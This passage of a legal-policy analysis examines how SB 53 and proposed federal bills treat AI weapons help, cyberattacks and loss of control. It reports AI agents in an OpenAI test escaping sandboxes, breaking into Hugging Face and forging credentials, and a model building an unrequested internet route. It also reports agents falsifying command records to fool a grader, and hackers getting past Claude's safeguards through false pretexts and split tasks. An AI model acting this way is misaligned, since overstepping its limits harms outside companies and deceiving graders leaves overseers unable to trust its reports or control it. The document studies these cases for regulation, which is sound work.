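- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it.
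- **CB-2:** the model can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type of weapon.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion earlier about Mythos 5, calling the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". CB-1 is close to the reading of "expert-level" that concerns what a beginner can do. CB-2 is much more demanding than anything in SB 53, because it requires a model that can substitute for a handful of the world's best specialists.

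The company also asked outside specialists to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. A basic synthesis of published work scores 1, so a model that assembled scattered facts could fall outside the public-information exclusion but still be well short of expert-level. A score of 3 means "expert-level, operationally specific guidance", and 4 is the level of a world-leading expert. The biology specialists gave a median of 2. In chemistry, two specialists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. SB 53 does not tie "expert-level" to any point on such a scale or provide a way to resolve disagreements between specialists.

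Anthropic made a stronger statement in August 2026, when it explained its biology safeguards by writing that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". Under the FRONTIER Act bill, that would come close to conceding that the help is not publicly available, and it would be hard to reconcile with the public-information exclusion in any of the three texts. The statement concerned the model's abilities, and Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The August update cut blocked biology requests by about 85 percent. The newer Fable 5.2 still has strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

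Critics object that this lets the regulated company set its own standard. A developer that wants to release a model quickly has a reason to choose a high threshold, and then decides whether the model has reached it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often describe their thresholds in subjective terms such as "severe", without a measurable condition. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, and that it remains legally unclear what would violate a developer's own framework under SB 53. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's CB-2 finding, notes that the finding depends on human-intensive evaluations. Outsiders cannot easily repeat these because the participants generally used a version of the model without its safeguards.

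Developers also decide when a user's activity is too dangerous to allow. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That may well have been the right decision, but SB 53 defines neither expert-level help nor a biological weapon, so Anthropic had to make it without those definitions.

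There are reasons to let developers set some of these thresholds, since they know their models best and a number written into a statute could be out of date within months. SB 53 also constrains them somewhat. It bans misleading statements and requires a large developer to publicly justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. These duties expose a company that quietly raises a threshold or lies about a test result, but they do much less about a threshold that was too high from the start, because a developer can follow it and describe it honestly.

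The FRONTIER Act would go further by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework. Licensed outside organizations would also assess whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. Regulators would then have to choose what evidence to accept, and the most convincing kind is slow to produce. The laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model in that time.

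## When does a cyberattack count?

Under SB 53, the risk of a cyberattack can count as catastrophic if a frontier model would carry out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A billion-dollar attack may therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal directs the model, however much the model helps. The proposed FRONTIER Act would add a new term, "cyber weapon", to address this gap.

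### Whose oversight counts

The clause in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) does not specify which human must oversee the model, so it most naturally includes anyone, even the attacker. A regulator could argue that oversight means trying to prevent a model from causing harm, which would exclude an attacker's instructions, but "intervention" does not imply that purpose. The bill's history also favors the developer, because the July 2025 draft covered models that assist in a cyberattack and the legislature removed that language.

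Suppose a gang tells a model to steal as much as it can from a bank, and the model takes $1.2 billion overnight with no one supervising it. The theft counts even though humans ordered it, so the clause is not limited to models that misbehave without being told to. If a gang member had stayed up to read the model's reports and approve each transfer, the developer could argue that the same theft does not count.

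Whether a human supervises an attack matters less for assessing risk beforehand than for reporting harm afterward. A model that can rob a bank unsupervised can also do it under supervision, so a developer that tests for the first ability learns about the second. However, the developer may leave out of its framework the danger from a model that could not manage an attack alone but would greatly help a skilled hacker. After an attack, developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a theft carried out under supervision would probably not qualify.

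SB 1047 would have covered more attacks carried out by people than SB 53 does. If someone blacked out a city by following a model's precise instructions, the attack would have counted under the final text of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed, but it would probably fall outside SB 53's cyberattack clause. The early draft of SB 1047 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed treated attacks the same whether a person or a model ran them.

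### What is a cyberattack?

SB 1047 defines critical infrastructure but not "cyberattack". SB 53 also leaves the word out of its list of defined terms, as does the FRONTIER Act bill. This makes no difference when a model breaks into a bank's network and erases its records, but other cases are harder:

- A model with a valid password deletes a company's database while trying to tidy it up.
- A company hires a model to test its defenses, and the test crashes its payment system.
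- A model floods a hospital's servers with traffic until nobody can use them, but never gets inside.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends largely on authorization. It covers people who enter or intentionally damage a computer without permission. By that standard, the flood is an attack, the deletion probably isn't, and whether the failed test is one depends on what the company agreed to. A court could borrow this approach for SB 53, but the act doesn't direct it to.

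SB 53 also leaves unclear whether a cyberattack requires intent. The four crimes listed beside it have their own rules about the offender's state of mind, but "cyberattack" has none. A developer could argue that the word "attack" implies intent. A regulator could reply that the legislature listed cyberattacks separately so that no one would have to prove what a model intended. This question could matter for the 2026 break-ins by models under test.

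New York could partly settle what counts as a cyberattack without a new statute. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's commentary *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A rule defining "cyberattack" would not bind California or Illinois, but their courts and agencies might find it useful.

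### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations and got into a few of them.

People chose the targets. The model then searched the networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic estimated that people made "perhaps 4-6" critical decisions per hacking campaign.

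The campaign probably had meaningful human oversight and would therefore fall outside the clause. The operators did very little of the work themselves, but they chose the victims, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorized the use of stolen passwords and made the final decision about which data to take. Judging oversight by who makes the decisions fits the statute better than judging it by who does the work, since a person can supervise work without doing it.

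A regulator could still quote Anthropic's own description of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Two minutes is also little time to review hours of work, and an operator who approves everything is not really supervising. But these operators had to check the model's work carefully, because the results often overstated what it had found and sometimes included made-up data.

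Attackers could check a more reliable model's work less, so more attacks ordered by humans may come under SB 53 as models improve, even if the law does not change. But attackers might still keep someone watching for their own reasons, and a developer cannot know in advance whether they will.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that some security specialists doubted Anthropic's claim that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. If they are right and humans did more of it, the campaign is even further from meeting the clause.

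Evasion of control is not a convincing alternative, because Claude was doing what its users wanted. The hackers got around Anthropic's safeguards by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. The campaign would probably have failed the harm test too, because Anthropic reported no loss near $1 billion and the intrusions were into separate organizations.

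### What "cyber weapon" adds

The U.S. House of Representatives bill includes cyber weapons in its clause on assistance, which applies even if a human is in charge throughout. The clause therefore covers the most obvious case in the gap, where a hacker gets a model to write a destructive program.

The bill's definitions section does not define "cyber weapon". SB 1047's findings had referred to "weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities", also without a definition. "Cyber weapon" could mean only a program built to do damage, such as one that spreads by itself and erases every computer it reaches, or it could mean any code that exploits a flaw. The narrower reading fits better with the word "release" and with the other weapons in the clause, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

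The 2025 campaign shows how much depends on this choice. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools, and Anthropic found that the hackers' own development work went mainly into connecting them. There is therefore no obvious weapon on the narrow reading, but the custom code that the model wrote to get into a network might be enough on the broad one. The developer would then point to the tools and argue that equivalent help was publicly available. That argument is only partly convincing, because the public tools do not come with something that can run them against several targets at once.

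Even the broad reading doesn't cover attacks that need no special code. Suppose a model spends a month helping a gang trick a bank's employees into revealing their passwords, and the gang then logs in and transfers $2 billion. The help was valuable, but nobody developed or released a weapon. Congress could cover this case by adding assistance with a cyberattack to the clause, much as California's July 2025 draft did. It would then have to decide how to treat ordinary programming help that later proved useful to a thief, though the requirement of a material contribution would settle many of those cases.

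### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves began taking cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange by trading volume. The FBI held North Korea responsible, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denies responsibility.

According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), Binance's incident report describes five months of preparation by the attackers. In June, an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his colleagues. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet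 developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to move the money.

The table compares these facts with SB 53.

| Part of the definition | Known facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion in property loss | $6.34 billion taken, about $2.85 billion of it later frozen or intercepted | Yes |
| A single incident | One campaign against one exchange, with dozens of transfers | Probably |
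| A frontier model | Binance has not named the model behind its AI tool | Unknown |
| Material contribution | The tool helped the attackers reach two more computers | Unknown |
| Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | People ran the campaign; how much the tool did by itself is unknown | Probably not |
| Evasion of control | The attackers misused the tool; there is no sign that it escaped anyone by itself | Probably not |

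The theft easily meets the requirement for the size of the loss. Stolen cryptocurrency counts as property, and about $3.5 billion is still missing after the freezes. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses, but that only shifts the loss to the company. Treating the theft as separate incidents would not help a developer much either, because the bitcoin alone exceeds the threshold. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that almost $400 million left in the first transactions, followed by $1.4 billion in bitcoin.

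The AI tool is much harder to assess. It may run on a frontier model that Binance rents from a large developer, or on a smaller model. If the model is smaller, the tool's part in the theft falls outside the definition. The attackers may also have used AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. That belief concerns the hackers' general methods and does not show that a model played the recruiter in this theft.

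Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the theft was conventional apart from the use of Binance's own tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." If so, the question of material contribution depends on what the tool did on October 20. It might have found a route the attackers would have missed, or it might have saved them an hour. Binance has hired a security company to review the incident, and its findings could settle this if they describe what the attackers asked the tool to do and how much it did without their guidance.

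If AI made little difference, there is no reason for an AI law to count the theft. But even if the review found that a frontier model had planned the whole operation and written all the malware on the hackers' instructions, the theft would probably still fall outside SB 53, because the hackers were supervising the model. That result is hard to defend for a law about the dangers of powerful models.

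The FRONTIER Act bill might cover that version of events, since malware written to take over an exchange is arguably a cyber weapon. So far, there is no evidence that a model helped write any such malware. Under the bill's wording, help from Binance's internal tool is literally not available to the public, but a court should probably ask whether an outsider could have gotten the same help elsewhere.

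### Which losses count

Stolen money is easier to count than the other losses most cyberattacks cause, such as interrupted work, corrupted data, exposed secrets and lost investor confidence. The laws treat these other losses differently or do not address them.

The cost of restoring erased records should count, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill both include intangible property. A ransom should also count, because it is a loss of money. Copied secrets are a harder case because the owner still has the originals. A stolen product design may be worth far less once a competitor has it, but estimates of the loss could easily differ by a factor of ten. SB 53 and the federal bill both exclude lost share value, which is sensible because share prices partly reflect the same repair bills and lost sales, and they often recover.

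Business interruption is the largest uncertainty. If an attack closes a factory for a month, the owner loses sales, and it is doubtful whether those sales were ever its "property". The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act avoids the problem by defining loss to include revenue lost because of an interruption of service. SB 53 has no such provision, and a developer would argue that the legislature could have copied that definition. The state's best reply is that SB 53 covers intangible property and that courts must construe it liberally. SB 1047 was more favorable to the state on this point because its cyberattack item referred to "damage" without mentioning property.

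NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017, shows how much money can depend on whether a cyberattack counts. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*. In its annual report for 2017, the drug company Merck, one of the worst-hit victims, reported about $260 million in lost sales and about $285 million in manufacturing and recovery costs after insurance.

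Lost sales were therefore nearly half of Merck's reported cost that year. If the same proportion held for every victim, NotPetya would have caused over $5 billion in other losses and would pass the $1 billion test whether or not lost sales count. With the same split, an attack that cost $1.5 billion in total would have caused only about $780 million in other losses, so it would pass only if lost sales count. The treatment of lost sales thus decides the outcome for fairly large attacks, but not for the very largest.

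NotPetya would probably satisfy the single-incident test because one release caused the damage, even though it spread to many companies. It is also perhaps the clearest example of a cyber weapon. If hackers today used a frontier model to write something similar and supervised it closely, SB 53's cyberattack clause probably would not cover the attack. The FRONTIER Act bill could, provided the model's help was not publicly available.

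### The same skill helps defenders

A model that is good at finding software flaws can help developers repair them, but it can also help attackers exploit them before they are repaired. The model may do identical work in both cases, including writing code that proves a flaw is real. A broad definition of "cyber weapon" could cover that code even when a defender asked for it.

In its account of the espionage campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities the hackers had used also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and said its own investigators had used the model extensively to analyze the evidence. Anthropic sells the model and so has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is sound, if incomplete. Withholding these abilities from everyone would deprive defenders of them and would not stop attackers who had another model.

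In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in hacking ability. To give defenders a head start, it let selected organizations use the model to secure their software, in a program called Project Glasswing. A review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This somewhat weakens the case that the model helps defenders, since they mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them. But defenders still benefit from knowing which flaws are exploitable, because they can repair those first.

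SB 53 was in force by then, but it did not require Anthropic to restrict the model, and Anthropic chose which organizations received access. Those organizations were probably using the model rather than evaluating it, so even this limited release would have counted as deployment, and Anthropic would have had to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment.

The proposed FRONTIER Act deals with dual use more directly. Its outside assessors would have to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. An assessor could therefore count defenders' repairs of software flaws as a benefit. But nobody has a reliable way to weigh thousands of small repairs against the risk of one very large attack.

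Restricting access to known customers has a practical advantage over judging each request by its stated purpose, because a developer can check the identity of a bank or a software company more easily than the intentions behind a prompt. The hackers in 2025 got Claude's help by claiming to be defenders, and a real defender might have sent the same messages. The drawback is that a small hospital is less likely to be selected than a large bank, though it may need the help more. A developer also can't be sure that a trusted customer will remain the only user, as happened when attackers turned Binance's own AI tool against it.

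## What counts as losing control, and did the 2026 escapes qualify?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Most people would call that a loss of control, but California's emergency office told legislators in August that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The office was right under most of the statute because the break-in hurt nobody, but a clause about deceptive models makes its conclusion less certain.

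### Evading control and losing control

SB 53 uses two phrases for losing control of a model and defines neither. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", while the reporting rules cover "loss of control". "Evading" suggests that the model acts to get around a restraint, whereas "loss of control" describes a result, whatever caused it.

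Suppose a hospital's drug-dispensing model gets stuck in a loop because of a programming fault and keeps ordering doses after staff tell it to stop. The staff have lost control of the model, but it has not evaded them. If this injured a patient, the developer would probably have to report the event, even though its published framework did not have to cover this risk.

The EU's Code of Practice and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* define loss of control more fully than the American statutes do. Under the Code, humans lose control when they can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The safety report uses the term for a more severe situation, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no easy way to regain it. A model that ignores its limits for a week may therefore meet the Code's definition for that week, but it doesn't meet the report's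 if engineers can still switch it off once they notice.

OpenAI's John Lindsay, who works on strategic security, did not choose between these meanings when California legislators questioned him on August 10. He said that loss of control has "technical and legal meanings" and declined to classify the Hugging Face case until the company had finished its investigation, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He mentioned two of the factors OpenAI considers, which are whether a model is pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. The first is a poor criterion by itself, because an agent that breaks into a company to get a high score on a test is still pursuing its objective.

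### Mistakes, instructions, theft and refusals

An ordinary mistake does not count under any of these definitions. A model that miscalculates a dose is still under its users' control, since they can correct it or switch it off. A model's mistake about its own situation, such as taking a real company's network for a practice target, is harder to classify. The model then does something its developer would have forbidden, but without trying to evade anyone's control.

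Escapes that somebody requested raise a different problem. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a case from April in which a researcher dared an early Mythos model from Anthropic to get out of a closed test system. The model got out and reported back as asked, then built itself a route to the wider internet. It evaded nobody by breaking out, because it was following instructions. Building the route is a better candidate for evasion, because it seems to have gone beyond what the researcher asked for.

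SB 53's phrase "developer or user" is hard to apply when the request comes from an outsider. If a criminal persuades a model to ignore its safeguards, the model follows its user's instructions but exceeds its developer's limits, and the statute literally covers evading the control of either one. On that reading, many cyberattacks directed by humans would count as evasion, although the legislature deliberately removed help with cyberattacks from the list of causes. A court would more likely find that the criminal, not the model, evaded the developer's control.

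Theft is similar. If thieves copy a model, its developer can't shut down the stolen copy, but the model has not evaded anyone and the thieves can still direct it. SB 53 treats stolen weights as a separate kind of incident from loss of control. The two overlap only if the model copies itself to an outside server, which would be both an unauthorized transfer and an escape.

A model that keeps running after its developer orders it to shut down is the clearest case of lost control. A chatbot that declines to write malware also resists its user, in a sense, but its developer trained it to refuse and can still change or stop it. The difference is whether some responsible person can still overrule the model, and SB 53 would be clearer if it included that distinction.

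### What a developer must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a loss of control causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

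A developer therefore has to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. A single minor injury is enough, but property damage does not count. If a model escaped and destroyed $900 million of a company's data, the developer would have to report the loss of control only if the escape also hurt someone, for example by causing a technician to break a wrist. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft described reportable incidents as ones that "have materialized", which fits this focus on harm that has already happened.

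Only the deception clause exempts tests. Safety researchers often give a model a hidden goal and an opportunity to disable its monitoring, to see whether it will. Without the exemption, a developer might have to report each test in which the model did so.

KQED made the exemption sound much broader than it is when it wrote that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". The text exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and an injury during any kind of test would still be reportable. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, says developers must report incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but it leaves out deception. The omission is significant because deception is the only reportable kind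 of incident that requires no harm.

New York's RAISE Act has the same four kinds of incident with the same injury conditions, according to IRMI, so it will have the same gap.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act bill would close much of the gap by dropping the injury condition for both loss of control and unauthorized access to weights. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but it makes the missing definition of "loss of control" much more important. Suppose a coding agent keeps deleting files for ten seconds after an engineer tells it to stop, and nobody is hurt. The developer would have to decide whether that was a loss of control under the federal bill, but not under SB 53, which requires an injury.

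Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23 and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that developers would have to report only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in happened during a structured test, so the bill might not require developers to report the incident its sponsors cited. The bill's draft dates from July 13, before anyone had disclosed the break-in.

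| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill | AI Kill Switch Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Only with death or bodily injury | Always | Outside structured testing |
| Unauthorized access to weights | Only with death or bodily injury | Always | Not listed |
| Deception of the developer | Only with materially increased catastrophic risk, outside tests designed to elicit it | Same | Hiding capabilities or actions from monitoring, outside structured testing |
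| Large-scale harm | When a catastrophic risk materializes | Same | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, outside structured testing |

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which models try to break into software and bring back a string of data as proof. In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. Each agent, a copy of a model working on one task, ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software through an internal service.

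Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its longer account from August, says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, so they should not have been able to discuss anything. Starting on July 8, agents that were stuck used flaws in the internal service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later joined the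 attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to find the answers. But some had read a research paper about the test and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained the proof. Much of their later work, including the break-in, was an attempt to learn about that check and fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents did this work "for no improvement on evaluation score".

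On July 10, agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. They got into the company's servers the next day, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access to several of its systems. They obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut it off and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. Meanwhile, the agents turned to OpenAI's network. An OpenAI security alert flagged that activity on July 19, and OpenAI connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

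OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a similar message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the internal service broke down in early July, the leaders handling the outage did not know how important this was. Their team fixed the immediate faults, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. OpenAI's systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. The company estimates that the systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

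Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and refused to join. Another hesitated for the same reason, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". OpenAI describes the episode as a warning that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It also says today's models present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", without calling this episode one.

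METR's report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but weak evidence about how well OpenAI handled it. The investigators spent six days at the company and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with AI. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates, could redact non-public information, and kept its safeguards and its response out of scope.

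### Did it meet the statute?

The table applies each part of SB 53's incident definition to these facts.

| Part of the statute | Known facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | Mainly an unreleased model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Almost certainly |
| Unauthorized access to weights, with death or injury | No known theft of weights and no known injury | No |
| Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Agents broke into another company over several days on their own | Yes |
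| Harm from a materialized catastrophic risk | No deaths and no known loss near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control | Agents left their sandboxes and defied OpenAI's limits until it stopped them | Probably |
| Death or injury from the loss of control | None known | No |
| Deceptive techniques | Agents falsified some records of their commands and forged administrator credentials | Yes |
| Against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring | The false records targeted an automated grader; the forged credentials targeted an OpenAI system | Arguable |
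| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | The test measured hacking | Probably |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents showed that they could jointly attack a real company | Arguable |

A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, so it has not materialized until harm on that scale occurs. A regulator might argue that the rule on materialized risks covers any harm from an unsupervised cyberattack, but this definition makes that argument weak.

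The remaining clause concerns deception, and METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it had, in which agents had falsified part of the record. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. All the falsifications METR saw were small tests and easy to notice, but it could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones.

OpenAI's best defense is that SB 53 requires deception "against the frontier developer", and the agents were not trying to deceive OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". When agents reasoned about altering transcripts, they wrote about fooling the automated grader. An agent trying to pass a test is much less worrying in its aim than one trying to hide from its makers.

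But a developer uses graders and transcripts to learn what its models do. An employee who tampers with a time clock deceives the employer, even if no manager ever looks at it. The agents' mistake about the grader does not clearly help OpenAI either, because the clause covers a model that uses deception "to subvert" monitoring and does not say the attempt must succeed.

The forged credentials may be a stronger ground than the false records. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents forged administrator credentials for the internal software service on July 13. Using a false identity to get past a company's access controls is deceptive in the ordinary sense, and these controls were plainly the developer's own. The statute's text does not limit deception to models that mislead people about their behavior, though OpenAI could reply that the legislature had such models in mind and that every computer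 intrusion would otherwise count as deception.

The exemption for tests probably does not apply, because the clause refers to deception that subverts the developer's controls, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking against software that the test supplied. OpenAI plainly had not intended the agents to attack its own systems. It could argue that a company that tells a model to hack should expect some trickery, but expecting a behavior is different from designing a test to elicit it. Some of the earlier misconduct also took place in training, outside any evaluation.

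The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This clause concerns the manner of the deception, and a few crude tests of false records add little to the risk of a billion-dollar attack. The incident as a whole surely revealed more danger than OpenAI had assumed. Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, found previously unknown flaws and entered a real company's systems, and OpenAI delayed major training runs in response. But OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. A regulator could answer that the model behaved this way inside OpenAI, where SB 53 also applies and those protections were missing.

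On balance, OpenAI had a reasonable case for not reporting, but a cautious company would have reported. Under the statute, the developer decides whether to report, at least at first, and has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to do so. The statute does not specify whose knowledge counts as discovery. A junior researcher may see something odd in a log without recognizing it as an incident, and a company that never analyzes its logs may not discover incidents at all.

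### What the state said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August 10 hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported this in September. The office's spokesperson defended the position, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

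That is a fair description of the law, and the limit is sensible. Companies suffer minor intrusions all the time, and an emergency office that received a report about each one would struggle to notice the important ones. But it leaves the question about deception unanswered. Snow testified more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their findings, so little was publicly known about falsified transcripts at that point.

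Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that SB 53 seemed to "leave gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She said loss of control counts only if it could foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. That is the test for catastrophic risk, but a loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person. She is still right about the gaps for cyberattacks, because they can do great damage without injuring anyone.

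State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's text largely supports that claim. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in any of several listed ways. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, both of which happened here. The definition required no injury and did not exempt tests.

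OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in revealed a risk without increasing it, since the models were just as capable of attacking a company the day before. But the agents gained access to real systems and shared their methods with one another, which made further harm more likely for a time. Hugging Face may not have been critical infrastructure under the bill, so the state would also have had to explain how the break-in raised the risk of an attack on critical infrastructure, or of another harm of comparable gravity.

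Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, and he does not have to rely on the incident rules. SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, which must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including risk from models that circumvent oversight. If OpenAI committed in its framework to monitoring that was not running in July, it could have violated the law even if it did not have to report the break-in.

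### The other break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru, who manages Anthropic's policy on cyber threats, told the California hearing that the company had found three cases in which its models entered the systems of real organizations. An outside vendor had left a test connected to the internet, although the models were told they had no access. The organizations had names very similar to those of the test's fictional targets.

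These cases look less like evasion than OpenAI's case does, because the models did not break out of a sandbox. But in a September assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, so the deception clause would not apply. One of the three models that Guru described was not a frontier model, and SB 53 only encourages reports about non-frontier models.

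Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to an August CNN report on Meta and a September Indian Express report on Google. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems or people in ten test runs. Mission Local also describes an OpenAI incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of it from Reuters in September, not from OpenAI. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require the companies to report that incident or those at Anthropic and Meta.

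### Proposals to change the rules

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law. Its change of mind is welcome, although OpenAI has just published a detailed account of its own failure and has an obvious interest in making competitors do the same.

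The request came about nine days before the legislative session ended, and no amendment appears to have followed. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), said California still had to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. SB 53's yearly official review may not help, since it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

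U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a committee vote in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The bill is still in committee. A containment rule could be clearer than a loss-of-control rule, because engineers can usually establish whether a model reached an off-limits network, whatever the model was trying to do.

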